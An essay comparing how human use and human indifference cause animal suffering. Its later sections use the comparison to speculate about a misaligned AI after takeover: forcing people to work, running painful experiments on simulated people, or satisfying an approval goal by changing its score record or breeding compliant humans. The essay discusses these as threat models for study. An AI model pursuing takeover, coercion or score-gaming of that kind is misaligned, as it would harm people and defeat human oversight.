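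Beausoleil, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic approach to evaluating and ranking the relative animal welfare impacts*, conclude that cholecalciferol and poisons like brodifacoum should be the last choice for killing possums, since less harmful poisons exist. Research may also make the worst poisons less harmful. *Combining Aspirin with Cholecalciferol (Vitamin D3)* found that possums given both died sooner and were ill for less time than those given either alone.

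### Why halfway control kills the most

The harvest formula also gives the number of animals a control programme has to kill. Suppose the forest in the earlier example held possums instead of deer, with the same numbers. People would have to kill 1,000 possums a year for ever to hold the population at 5,000, half the carrying capacity, but only 360 a year to hold it at 1,000. The yearly kill is highest at half the carrying capacity because the population grows fastest at that size.

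Over 30 years, the first policy kills about 35,000 possums and the second about 20,000, including the initial cull. Complete eradication kills the original 10,000 and any born during the campaign, after which the killing stops if no possums get back in. A programme that protects native birds only moderately well may therefore kill the most predators.

This favours eradication over endless control, even for someone who cares only about the possums and accepts that people will go on killing them. But the calculation leaves out how the possums die. If eradication requires brodifacoum while control can rely on good traps, 10,000 slow deaths could involve more suffering than 35,000 quick ones. Control of barred owls is endless, because more can always arrive from areas where nobody is shooting them.

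Possums and barred owls are much closer to the ant than to the hen, since they were already there and people would prefer to have none. Each death may be as painful as anything on a farm, but the suffering lasts minutes, hours or weeks instead of most of a life, and managers have no reason to breed replacements.

### The dispute over compassionate conservation

Most conservationists accept that they must sometimes kill individual animals to save a species. *Individuals Matter* connects this view to the American ecologist Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by whether they preserved the whole community of living things. The compassionate conservation movement rejects the idea that individuals should come second. *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist* lists its principles as "first, do no harm", "individuals matter", inclusivity and peaceful coexistence. On this view, a possum matters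 as much in New Zealand, where it is a pest, as in Australia, where it is native.

Critics reply that the movement would let rare species die out. They also argue that it can fail by its own standard, the welfare of individual animals. *Consequences Matter* argues that a rule against doing harm does not always promote that welfare. Driscoll and Watson want an ethic that looks beyond the bullet or bait to "the unseen suffering caused by taking no action". In 2010, one feral cat near Mount Ruapehu killed 102 short-tailed bats in a week. If a trap had killed that cat the week before, the cat would have suffered for a few minutes and the bats would have escaped.

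*Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* argues that compassion is not the same as keeping total suffering low. It holds that sentient animals are persons in the moral sense, so nobody may treat them merely as a means to an end, even a good one. Most people accept something like this for humans, since they would not let a doctor kill one patient to save five.

It also points out that the critics' case depends on the factual claim that killing programmes often minimise suffering. The bat example shows why this is hard to establish. Killing the cat only postpones the bats' deaths. They will later die of cold, hunger, disease or another predator, and so will any young they have in the meantime. The cull reduces suffering only if the extra life is worth having or the later deaths are easier. Nobody has shown this for most culls, and managers seldom need to, because they judge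 success by the size of the protected population.

The critics are still right that people who leave predators alone remain responsible for what happens. People brought the cats to New Zealand, and choosing not to trap them leaves the bats in danger. Some of the conflict between protecting species and protecting individuals disappears when both need the same thing. *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist* observes that animals often depend on their group. For example, a larger group is safer from predators, and a very small population suffers from inbreeding. A welfare scientist can therefore have good reasons to protect a population without valuing it for its own sake.

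### What sparing animals costs

Fertility control lets managers reduce a population without killing animals. In 2016 New York City began giving vasectomies to the male deer on Staten Island. By 2020 contractors had operated on well over a thousand of them, at a cost of several million dollars, or thousands per deer, and the herd had shrunk by about a fifth. The method is slow because existing deer live out their lives. It also works poorly where fertile animals can move in from nearby, which is less of a problem on an island.

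Sterilizing predators can be too slow to save a rare bird. A sterile stoat still eats chicks until it dies, and a sterile barred owl still keeps spotted owls out of its territory. Managers who want predators gone within a season therefore have a strong reason to kill them, even if they would gladly pay more for a gentler method.

Americans have accepted much higher costs for wild horses. The federal government removes horses from western rangeland to limit the herds, but public opposition has largely prevented it from killing healthy ones. It keeps more than 60,000 in pens and pastures, which costs roughly $100 million a year, or about $1,600 a horse. A contraceptive vaccine could reduce the number of removals, but the common version wears off after about a year, and someone then has to find the mare and dart her again.

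The difference between spending $1,600 a year on a horse and $38 on poisoning possums in a hectare of forest has little to do with how much horses and possums can suffer. People like horses, and in New Zealand they mostly hate possums. Strong enough affection changes what managers are willing to do, even when the animals cause problems. But many of the horses it saves will spend the rest of their lives in captivity.

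## How the animals people ignore fare by comparison

Governments pay people to kill possums and to feed wild horses, but nobody meant to do anything to most of the wild animals that people harm. These animals fly into windows, hide from a harvester in the crop it is cutting, or return in spring to a marsh that has been turned into a car park. They are the closest real counterpart to the ant, so the claim that being needed is worse than being ignored depends on how they fare.

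### Deaths that nobody intends

Arguments about food and animal welfare usually concern what farmers do to livestock on purpose. Hampton, Hyndman and colleagues point out that many harms from producing food are indirect and unintended. *Paper Review*, a summary of their work, lists several, including voles and mice that die when farmers plough fields and deer fawns that harvesting machines cut open.

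The best-studied victims are birds that hit buildings in the United States, often because glass reflects the sky or trees. *Bird–building collisions in the United States*, an analysis of 23 studies, estimates that 365 to 988 million birds die this way each year, with a median of 599 million. About 56% of the deaths occur at low-rise buildings, most of the rest at houses, and very few at skyscrapers.

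Some birds hit a window, fly away and die later. Ar Kornreich of Fordham University and colleagues therefore examined more than 3,150 cases of injured birds taken to rehabilitation centres, and found that only 40% recovered well enough for release. Applying that share to all collisions, they estimated over 1.09 billion deaths a year, according to Gizmodo's *Bird deaths from window strikes are way higher than we ever imagined*. Birds in care are not a typical sample, though, because people tend to pick up those too badly hurt to fly, but those birds also get treatment that most never receive.

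Daniel Klem, an ornithologist at Muhlenberg College, thinks even this figure is too low. He used 1,356 observations of collisions to show that many leave no mark on the glass and no body nearby, according to Audubon's *Window Strikes Are Even Deadlier for Birds Than We Thought*. National Geographic gives his range as 1.28 to 3.46 billion. Both ends are almost exactly 3.5 times those of the older range, so Klem seems to have scaled up the earlier estimate rather than made an independent one.

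Scott Loss and colleagues estimated in 2014 that vehicles kill 89 to 340 million birds a year on American roads. Figures for mammals and frogs are much rougher. David Pimentel and colleagues assumed in 1992 that American farmers exposed 672 million birds a year to pesticides and that a tenth of them, or 67 million, died. Faunalytics' *If You Eat, You Harm Animals* notes that governments have since banned many pesticides because of their effects on birds and fish, so old death rates no longer apply.

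The death toll from crop farming is the most uncertain. One estimate is 7.3 billion animals a year in the United States, or about 57 per harvested hectare. The philosophers Bob Fischer and Andy Lamey examined the evidence and concluded that this number "is clearly too high" (quoted in Anthropocene Magazine, 2018). Animals that seem to have died in a harvest may only have moved to the edge of the field, and a death rate from one crop or region may not hold for another.

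It is also hard to say who is responsible for the deaths of animals in crop fields. Tew and Macdonald (1993) put radio collars on 33 wood mice in English cereal fields. The harvester killed one, and predators caught 17 more after the harvest removed the mice's cover. Predators might have eaten many of those mice later anyway. Some of the mice may have been alive only because of the farmer, since a field of ripe grain offers plenty of food and few predators. Fischer and Lamey ask whether these possibilities should change how we count the deaths.

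| Cause in the United States | Estimated deaths a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 365–988 million birds | 23 studies |
| Buildings, with later deaths | over 1.09 billion birds | survival of birds in care |
| Windows (Klem) | 1.28–3.46 billion birds | observed collisions |
| Vehicles | 89–340 million birds | roadside studies |
| Pesticides | 67 million birds | assumed exposure and death rates |
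| Growing crops | 7.3 billion animals (too high) | death rates from a few places |

### Which populations grow and which shrink

Clearing land kills some animals and prevents others from being born. In 2019, Rosenberg, Dokter and colleagues combined surveys from across North America and found nearly 3 billion fewer birds than in 1970, a loss of 29%. Weather radar, which detects migrating flocks, showed a similarly steep fall over ten years.

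The 3 billion figure is the drop in the number of birds, not the number people killed. A loss of 29% over 48 years is about 0.7% a year, so deaths had to exceed births only slightly. Some of the missing birds died early, but others never hatched and so didn't suffer.

The decline of North American birds is speeding up in places. Leroy, Jarzyna and Keil (2026), in *Acceleration hotspots of North American birds' decline are associated with agriculture*, analysed counts of 261 species from 1987 to 2021. They found significant declines in 122 species, 63 of which were declining at an accelerating rate. The average fall was about 15% (Leroy, 2026, *Bird losses are accelerating across North America, particularly in farming regions*). Agricultural intensity predicted the acceleration better than temperature did (Mongabay, 2026, *Warming and farming hasten bird losses across North America, study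 shows*). Leroy cannot say which farming practices do the most damage, because fertiliser, pesticides and habitat loss tend to occur together. Pesticides may poison birds directly, but they also kill the insects that birds eat, which can cause birds to starve slowly.

Ducks, geese and other waterfowl became more common while most other North American birds became rarer. Waterfowl numbers rose by 56%, according to BioNumbers' *Gains and losses across the North American avifauna*, while grassland birds declined by 53%. In WHYY's *North America has lost 3 billion birds, scientists say*, Rosenberg credits hunters, who wanted plenty of waterfowl to shoot and campaigned for them.

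Mammals show a much larger contrast. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) compares mammals by biomass, the combined weight of all living animals of a kind. In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, whose researchers led the work. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts livestock and pets at 59% of all mammal biomass, people at 36% and wild mammals at 5%.

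But most of the wild mammals lost, by weight, lived in the sea. Land mammals made up only about 50 of the 200 million tonnes in 1850, and marine mammals have declined by about 70% since then. So over 100 million tonnes of the loss came from the sea, much of it from whales. People hunted whales for oil and meat without having to breed them, and whale numbers collapsed. Fishing boats likewise take over a trillion wild fish a year. Using animals increases their numbers only when people control their breeding or, as with ducks, protect the wild population.

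The bird figures are less certain. Poultry make up about 71% of all bird biomass and wild birds 29%, but two ways of estimating the weight of wild birds gave 5 million and 24 million tonnes. Our World in Data calculates that the wild share could therefore be between 14% and 44%, so poultry outweigh wild birds even on the higher estimate.

Weight is also a poor guide to how many animals might suffer, since one 500-kilogram cow weighs as much as 25,000 mice. Wild birds probably still outnumber the 33 billion or so chickens alive at any time. One older estimate was 200 to 400 billion wild birds, and a newer one was 50 billion, with a range from 3.9 billion to 2.1 trillion.

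Livestock and wild animals can also be compared on the same land. *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* covers the country's rangelands from 1977 to 2016. Sheep and goat numbers rose by 76%, while 18 common wild species declined by 68% on average. Cattle also declined, by 25%, so being useful to people did not guarantee that an animal's numbers would grow.

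### Used and ignored animals on four measures

Most of the estimates of unintended deaths are American, so the fairest comparison is with American farms, which kill over 9 billion chickens a year for meat. Adding the highest figure for each cause in the table of deaths gives about 11 billion ignored animals. If we use Kornreich's figure for buildings and suppose that crop farming kills 1 billion, the total is about 2.5 billion. So people may kill fewer ignored animals than chickens, or slightly more.

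The harm lasts much longer on farms. Most of the birds that died in rehabilitation centres took at least a day to die, and American Bird Conservancy (2024) describes hidden fractures, bruising and eye ulcers. If all 11 billion animals spent 24 hours in disabling pain, which is far too long for a mouse caught by an owl, the total would be about 270 billion hours. The Welfare Footprint Institute's estimates imply about 49 hours of disabling pain for a conventional meat chicken, or 440 billion hours for 9 billion of them, not counting hens or pigs.

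The ignored animals may suffer more intensely, since an hour with a severed leg is probably worse than an hour of lameness. If an hour of dying were twice as bad as an hour of a chicken's disabling pain, the highest estimate for ignored animals would exceed the estimate for chickens. With 2.5 billion deaths, an hour of dying would have to be seven times as bad for the ignored animals' total to exceed the chickens'.

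The fourth measure is how people change the number of animals. A hatchery replaces every chicken that a farmer kills, and each replacement can suffer as much as the last. Nobody replaces a warbler that hits a window, and if a car park covers a nesting site, there may be fewer warblers from then on. People do increase the numbers of some animals by accident, such as mice in grain fields and rats in sewers.

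| Measure | Animals people breed for use | Birds and mammals people ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Killed each year in the US | over 9 billion chickens | roughly 2.5–11 billion |
| How long the harm lasts | often much of a life | seconds to days, longer if they starve |
| How intense it is | mostly moderate, sometimes severe | often severe |
| Effect on numbers | people breed replacements | usually fewer, with exceptions |

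So people have probably caused more suffering among birds and mammals by breeding them for use than by ignoring them. The difference in hours of suffering is not overwhelming on the highest estimates for ignored animals, but those estimates require several unlikely assumptions at once. The difference also grows over time, because farming keeps producing new animals that suffer.

### How the two groups differ from the start

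Which animals people use depends partly on which ones they can keep. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large plant-eating mammals and found that people had domesticated only 14. The others grew too slowly, would not breed in captivity or were too dangerous. The comparison therefore shows what happens to animals that people want and can keep. Animals that people want but can't keep may be hunted instead, as whales were.

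Comparing close relatives removes part of this problem. Dogs and wolves are related closely enough to interbreed, but there are nearly a billion dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves. All the dogs in the world weigh about as much as all the wild land mammals, according to Our World in Data. This comparison is still imperfect, because people shot and poisoned wolves to protect sheep rather than simply ignoring them.

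A second difficulty is that people harm many ignored animals to feed the ones they use. Livestock occupy 26% of the world's land, and their feed takes up a third of all arable land, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*. Pasture covers 70% of the deforested part of the Amazon. A mouse that dies in a field of cattle feed is in one sense a victim of indifference, since nobody wanted it for anything, but it would not have died there if nobody had wanted beef. Counting such deaths as harm from use makes use look worse. Not all deaths from clearing land can be counted this way, because people would still clear land to grow crops and build houses if they gave up meat entirely.

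People are also not completely indifferent to the animals they ignore. Strangers took thousands of stunned birds to rehabilitation centres, and householders can buy inexpensive window coverings that help birds see the glass. The pesticide bans show that people will sometimes pay to spare animals they have no use for. People also need soil, rain and pollinators, which gives them selfish reasons to leave some habitat alone. An agent with none of these motives would kill far more animals, as in Soares's scenario of an AI that takes all the sunlight, and would leave fewer to suffer later.

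### Whether wild animals suffer more than they enjoy

When a warehouse replaces a meadow, the animals that would have lived there in later years never exist, and a small difference in the average quality of those lives can determine whether the warehouse does more good than harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that construction kills 1,000 small animals, each of which suffers 1 unit, and that 5,000 others would have been born there every year. If the average welfare score of those lives would have been −0.1, the warehouse prevents 500 units of suffering a year and offsets the suffering from construction in two years. With an average of +0.1, it prevents 500 units of good a year, in addition to the harm done by construction.

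In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that most wild animals have bad lives. If a population stays the same size, each mother leaves on average one daughter that survives to breed. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs at a time, so nearly all of her young must die before they can breed. Ng thinks an animal that breeds probably has a good life, but one that starves or gets eaten before it can mate probably does not.

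His example is an animal that has ten young, three of which survive. If each survivor's life is worth 2 units and each of the other lives is worth −1, the total is 6 − 7 = −1. If the animal had only five young and two survived, the total would be 4 − 3 = 1. Natural selection can favour the first outcome because it leaves more survivors, regardless of how the others feel.

Ng also offered a mathematical argument, which he called the "Buddhist Premise". It assumes that pleasure evolved to reward success and suffering to punish failure, and that both use up some of an animal's resources. Let *f*(*c*) be the intensity of feeling that *c* units of resources produce. The function is the same for pleasure and suffering, and each extra unit adds less feeling than the one before.

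Suppose *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds. If *a* is the cost of the pleasure of success and *b* the cost of the suffering of each failure, the total cost is *a* + *nb*. Natural selection favours the largest contrast between success and failure, *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*), for a given total cost. The best split satisfies

*f*′(*b*) = *n* *f*′(*a*),

where *f*′ is the extra feeling from a little more cost. When failure is common, suffering is expensive to provide, and so each failure hurts less.

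Total suffering is *n* *f*(*b*) and total pleasure is *f*(*a*). Ng concluded that diminishing returns were enough to make suffering larger. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, corrected this. Replacing *n* with *f*′(*b*)/*f*′(*a*) shows that suffering is larger only when

*f*(*b*) *f*′(*b*) > *f*(*a*) *f*′(*a*).

Each side is half the slope of *f*². Since *a* is larger than *b*, suffering is sure to exceed pleasure if *f*² also has diminishing returns, which is a stricter condition than Ng used. Three possible functions show how much the result depends on this condition when 100 animals fail for each one that succeeds.

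| Intensity of feeling, *f*(*c*) | Total suffering compared with total pleasure |
|---|---|
| *c*<sup>1/3</sup> | 10 times as much |
| *c*<sup>1/2</sup> | the same |
| *c*<sup>2/3</sup> | one hundredth as much |

All three functions have diminishing returns, and nobody knows which of them, if any, describes a real animal. In another example, which used a logarithmic function, Groff and Ng found that a higher failure rate could raise or lower average welfare. The example also suggested that species with more intense experiences may suffer more relative to their enjoyment.

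In a talk, Groff said the correction leaves the balance of enjoyment and suffering uncertain and doesn't show that wild animals enjoy their lives. The correction also doesn't affect the simpler argument that most young animals die soon after birth. Mal Graham of the Wild Animal Initiative, a research group, replied that this argument is weak for ants, because most ants never breed even if they live long, busy lives.

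Some readers took the correction as a reason for optimism, since it suggests that animals which usually die young may suffer less when they do. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* gives several reasons for doubt. An adult mayfly lives for a day or two and has little use for pain that teaches it to protect its legs. A sea turtle has hundreds of young, most of which die early, but a survivor may need its limbs for 50 to 80 years. Natural selection therefore favours turtles that can feel the full pain of an injury from the time they hatch, so the hatchlings that birds eat can feel it too.

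Hunger has to stay unpleasant, however often an animal feels it, to keep the animal looking for food. Parasites and arthritis can also cause pain for months without preventing an animal from breeding. The essay argues that lasting happiness is less common than lasting suffering, since an animal in constant bliss would stop doing what it must to survive.

These points seem right, but they don't establish that suffering exceeds pleasure across all wild animals. The argument from early deaths is also incomplete, because many young die as eggs or larvae, perhaps before they can feel anything, and others die quickly. If 6,000 tadpoles each suffered for one minute, they would suffer for 100 hours in total, less than a quarter of the time a caged hen spends in disabling pain. If each suffered for an hour, the total would be 6,000 hours. Researchers would have to study how particular animals live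 and die to find out which total is closer.

For birds and mammals, this uncertainty affects whether clearing their habitat is good or bad, but it does not make farming look much better. If their lives are mostly miserable, having fewer of them reduces suffering. If their lives are mostly good, clearing their habitat causes a serious loss of happiness, but it doesn't produce a new generation of suffering animals each year as a hen farm does.

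### Why insects could reverse the result

Tomasik applies the pessimistic view of nature to ants that builders crush to make room for an art gallery. He thinks ants benefit on the whole because their lives contain so much suffering. The crushed ants gain little, unless being crushed spares them something worse. Any benefit comes from preventing the lives of the ants that would have lived there later.

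Reducing Suffering's *Crop cultivation and wild animals* makes a similar argument about farmland. Harvesting kills animals painfully, but Tomasik expects crops to support fewer vertebrates than the habitat they replace, and he counts that as a gain. On this view, an indifferent agent could do better than the zero it scored in the earlier model, because clearing land for its own purposes also prevents suffering that would otherwise have happened. Someone who thinks most ants enjoy their lives would count the same gallery as a loss.

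Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or roughly 600,000 for every chicken. If an ant's suffering counts for a ten-thousandth as much as a chicken's, and people's use of land raised or lowered the number of ants by 2%, the change would be equivalent to adding or removing 40 billion chickens, more than are now alive. Ants are only a small part of all insects. Pesticides kill enormous numbers of insects, perhaps painfully, but may also leave fewer to suffer in later years.

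Nobody knows whether most insects can suffer, or whether people have increased or reduced insects' total suffering. Anyone who gives insects no moral weight can still conclude that people have done more harm to the birds and mammals they breed than to those they ignore. But if an ant counts even a ten-thousandth as much as a chicken, we cannot yet say whether people have caused more suffering overall by using animals or by being indifferent to them.

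## Whether an AI would have a use for people

People breed chickens because nothing else gives them chicken meat as cheaply. In an online exchange about what might follow an AI takeover, Vladimir Nesov argued that this makes farming a poor guide to our own future. Farm animals suffer, he wrote, as a side effect of the ways people get something valuable out of them. A superintelligence would have nothing to get out of us, so we would not suffer for that reason. He also thinks it would give up little by leaving people alive, but a great deal by letting them compete for the reachable universe. He therefore sees a moderate chance that humanity survives with a trivial share of the universe, and considers cruel treatment unlikely because it would serve no purpose.

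If he is right, people would never be in the hen's position. At worst they would be in the ant's.

Another participant in the exchange was not reassured by humanity's record with other species. This participant wrote that people have exterminated or enslaved other species as far as their power allowed, sparing only those that did not compete with them or that they could not wipe out. The participant added that most non-human mammals and birds now alive, measured by weight, are more miserable than such animals have ever been.

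That is a good answer to anyone who expects powerful beings to be kind, but it doesn't refute Nesov. Livestock and poultry make up most of the weight of those mammals and birds, and people keep these animals because they need them. The species people wiped out were mostly in the way or worth hunting. Both facts fit his view that the harm comes from what the stronger party stands to gain. But his argument depends on people having no use at all, which is partly an economic question. An agent that gives no weight to people's welfare will keep them for their usefulness only if they produce more than their upkeep requires and nothing else does the same work with fewer resources.

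### Labour while machines are still limited

AI systems already have some use for people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes RentAHuman, a startup that helps AI agents hire people for physical jobs. In February 2026 it had more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when it noticed supplies were low. These people are paid and can turn the work down, so their situation is very different from that of farmed hens.

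An AI that had seized power might need far more workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and their machines could maintain themselves and keep growing even if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it a 10 or 20% chance of never happening.

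Lee's doubts are mostly about robots' bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, and a human body can work for decades, whereas nobody will pay for a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out. Many jobs also need somebody in a particular place, such as a crawl space or a mine in Chile. Cotra thinks poor control holds robots back more than poor hardware does, and that smarter AI will control them better.

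They also consider an intermediate stage, in which an AI makes the decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything affordably, and that it would require tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks a few thousand could plausibly be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee hopes people would not accept it. If they had no choice, this would be the closest thing to a farm for humans, because the AI would need their bodies and could ignore everything else about them.

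How long that stage lasts depends on what robots cost. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker on $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. But an AI that forced people to work would save only their upkeep by replacing them. Suppose upkeep is $10 a day per person and each person works 12 hours a day. The robot then does the work of two people and saves $20 a day, so it takes 1,500 days, or about four years, to pay for itself. If the robot wears out after a year, forced labour is cheaper.

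So robots could replace paid workers long before they were cheaper than slaves. The gap might not last. Binder expects robot production to rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years of AI matching people at mental work. At $2,000 each, robots would pay for themselves in 100 days even if they replaced forced workers. The calculation leaves out the costs of guards and sabotage, which would make forced workers more expensive, and of electricity and repairs, which would make robots more expensive.

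On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra names three points along this path. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce something without people, however badly. They reach "parity" when removing the machines would slow the work more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. Computers have already reached supremacy in chess, where a human teammate can only defer to the machine. Past that point, people's work is worth less than the food they need. Nesov is probably right about labour if the AI is a superintelligence with plenty of robots, but he could be wrong about the years before such an AI exists.

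### Whether a weaker AI would depend more on living bodies

*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, an essay posted online in March 2026, is mainly about those years. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) It argues that people keep farm animals because they can't yet make protein or leather from scratch as cheaply, and that an AI just strong enough to defeat humanity would be in a similar position. Such an AI might need people as workers, as a way to model human behaviour, or as parts of systems it could not yet build. It would also fight a longer and cruder war, whereas a much stronger AI might kill everyone within hours or days. The essay concludes that if alignment is going to fail, it would be better for it to fail later, when the AI is more capable.

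This applies only to AIs that win. A weaker AI is more likely to lose, and its attempt might frighten people into preventing the next one. Suppose a weaker AI would cause three times as much suffering as a stronger one if it won, but would win only one time in four, while the stronger one would always win. The weaker AI would then cause a quarter less suffering on average. The essay acknowledges this objection but does not estimate how well people would use the warning from a failed attempt.

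Farming only partly supports the claim. As people became more capable during the twentieth century, they made farm animals suffer more. Vitamin supplements, antibiotics and ventilated sheds let farmers keep tens of thousands of chickens indoors. Greater ability may eventually end the use of animals, but so far it has expanded it. The essay also describes a "dangerous middle zone", in which an AI can overpower people but can't do without them. This idea is more convincing than the claim in the essay's title.

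An AI that kept improving would not need people's work for long. One reader objected that some AIs might want people to suffer, and was told that a weak AI of this kind would become a strong one, so the period in between would hardly matter. The same argument might apply to the period in which a weak AI merely uses people. Fifty million people working in misery for 10 years would add up to 500 million years of suffering. A stronger AI with a trillion simulated workers would exceed this within a year if even one in a thousand of them suffered as badly.

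The essay concedes in its last line that the substitutes a strong AI builds might suffer too, if they are sentient. This is a bigger concession than it appears, because the claim is about total suffering, which would include theirs. The essay shows only that a weaker AI would have more reason to make *humans* suffer.

### Information from people and simulated people

An AI might also want to study people. An article in Scientific American imagines one that optimises everything in people's lives for health and happiness, down to the salt in each mouthful of food. To do this, it would have to keep experimenting on individuals, possibly in simulated realities. The article suggests that giving feedback in these experiments will be the last human job, and that it will end when computers understand people completely. An AI with less friendly aims could want the same knowledge to predict who might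 resist it.

Information is different from eggs, because an AI can copy a finding for ever, whereas someone who eats an egg today needs another tomorrow. Most questions also don't require many people. The sample needed to estimate a percentage to within one point, with 95% confidence, is at most

1.96² × 0.5² / 0.01² ≈ 9,600,

however large the population is. An AI with power over 8 billion people could therefore answer a typical question by experimenting on about one in 800,000 of them. On the other hand, scientists have never run out of questions about mice.

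An AI could often use a statistical model in place of a mind that can feel, and the model would need fewer resources. A company that wants to know which advertisement people will click on doesn't need to build anything that can feel. But to learn how somebody would behave after ten years alone, an AI might need a model so detailed that it went through something like ten years of loneliness. Laboratories have a similar problem when they study untreated pain, because the animals have to be in pain.

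A detailed simulation might still take fewer resources than using a living person, and the AI could run it a million times. People would then no longer be useful as experimental subjects, but there could be far more suffering than if they were. Nesov's argument may be right about living people, but it doesn't rule out suffering among simulated ones.

### Goals that mention people

An AI might use people for labour or information as a means to its other goals. Its final goals might also refer to people, since developers train AI systems on human preferences. *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* notes that existing models often behave in ways nobody predicted, which makes it hard to estimate how likely a misaligned AI is to have goals involving human minds. It also refers to several arguments that extinction is much more likely than suffering for people alive today.

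Suppose an AI ends up wanting human approval. Whether it has any use for people depends on what exactly it wants.

| What the AI wants | A cheap way to get it | Likely suffering |
|---|---|---|
| A high score in a record | Change the record | None, unless people get in the way |
| Human-looking things that express approval | Build puppets | None, if they feel nothing |
| Human minds in a state of approval | Simulate that state | Unclear, since the state may be pleasant |
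| Approval that people give freely | Treat people well | Little |
| Approval from living people, however it gets it | Drugs, threats or selective breeding | Possibly a great deal |

Each row is a different goal, so the AI would not pick one because it needed few resources. Training might not determine which goal the AI acquires, because the goals are usually met together during training. When people approve of an answer, they say so, and the system records a high score. An AI would reveal which goal it had learned only if it had enough power to achieve one without the others.

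For the two goals at the top of the table, substitutes that can't suffer are easy to make and take far fewer resources than people. An AI that wants freely given approval needs people, but it has a reason to treat them well. The dangerous case is in the last row. People did something similar to dogs by breeding the friendly ones, and an AI could presumably do it faster.

### How horses lost their jobs and farm animals did not

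The suffering of cart horses ended mainly because people stopped keeping them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, most of them working animals. By 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars had spread, it had about 3 million, an average fall of 4.7% a year. If a horse lives for about 20 years, roughly one in 20 dies each year anyway, so owners could have reduced the numbers this much almost entirely by not breeding replacements, although they did send many horses to slaughter.

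Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, explains why engines replaced horses so completely and why he expects people to do better. Engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning that one engine replaced about the same number of horses in every job, so there was no task at which horses were relatively good. Horses also couldn't operate the new machines, so the machines didn't make them more productive. The people who grew richer from engines spent the money on things horses could not provide.

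AI might do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists, in which case people could specialise in economics. People can also learn to use new machines. And as Tabarrok points out, people own the AI systems, so they can spend the proceeds on things other people make. They would lose this income if an AI took over. Specialising and learning to use new machines might still keep people productive, but an AI that owned everything would compare what they produced with the cost of keeping them alive. Tabarrok's worst case, which he considers unlikely, is that fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence take over many jobs without adding much to technological progress or incomes.

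Substitutes for meat have done much worse than substitutes for horses. American shops sold about $1.4 billion of plant-based meat in 2021 and $1.2 billion in 2024, roughly 1% of their meat sales. The revenue of Beyond Meat, one of the best-known producers, fell from $465 million to $326 million over the same period. In 2021 plant-based meat cost about twice as much per pound as beef in the United States and more than four times as much as chicken. A steep rise in beef prices has since narrowed the gap with beef, but most farmed land animals are chickens. Price does affect sales. After the supermarket chain Lidl cut the prices of its own vegan products in Germany in 2023 to match the animal versions, it reported that their sales rose by more than 30%.

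Cultivated meat, which is grown from cell cultures, is still rare in 2026. Singapore approved the first product in 2020 and the United States followed in 2023, but companies have struggled to make it cheaply in large amounts. One chicken product that went on sale in a Singapore butcher's shop in 2024 was only 3% cultivated cells, and most of the rest was plant protein. Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023, and seven American states had passed bans by the end of 2025, two of which expire in 2027. These bans could matter a great deal if the price falls. Plant-based meat must sell badly for other reasons, since it is legal in all of those places.

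The main difference between horses and cattle seems to be what customers want from them. People who hired a cart wanted a load moved and did not mind what pulled it, but people who buy steak want it to taste like steak and may also want it to come from a cow. Over decades, tractors also became better than horses at most farm work, whereas many people still think plant-based burgers are worse than beef.

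A good substitute for an animal product may do little for the animals if people have another use for them. Until the 1980s, people with diabetes injected insulin from the pancreases of slaughtered pigs and cattle. Modified bacteria now make human insulin, but this can't have spared many pigs, because farmers were raising them for pork anyway. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps during the nineteenth century, but whalers got faster ships and new customers, including margarine makers, and killed almost 3 million whales in the twentieth century.

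An AI should find it easier to give up human labour than people have found it to give up meat, because it would have no reason to prefer a human-made bolt to a robot-made one. But an AI that no longer needed people as workers might find another use for them that nobody has thought of, as people did with whales.

### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) thinks they are wrong about why we don't. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending cracks and chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. Even if they charged $5, they would be much cheaper than a human cleaner at $35 an hour.

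People can't take most of these services by force. Killing the ants would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs. According to Grace, the main reason we don't trade with them is that we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. Ants may also be unable to remember a deal. If we could tell them that leaving the kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. An AI will be able to talk to people, so this obstacle will not apply.

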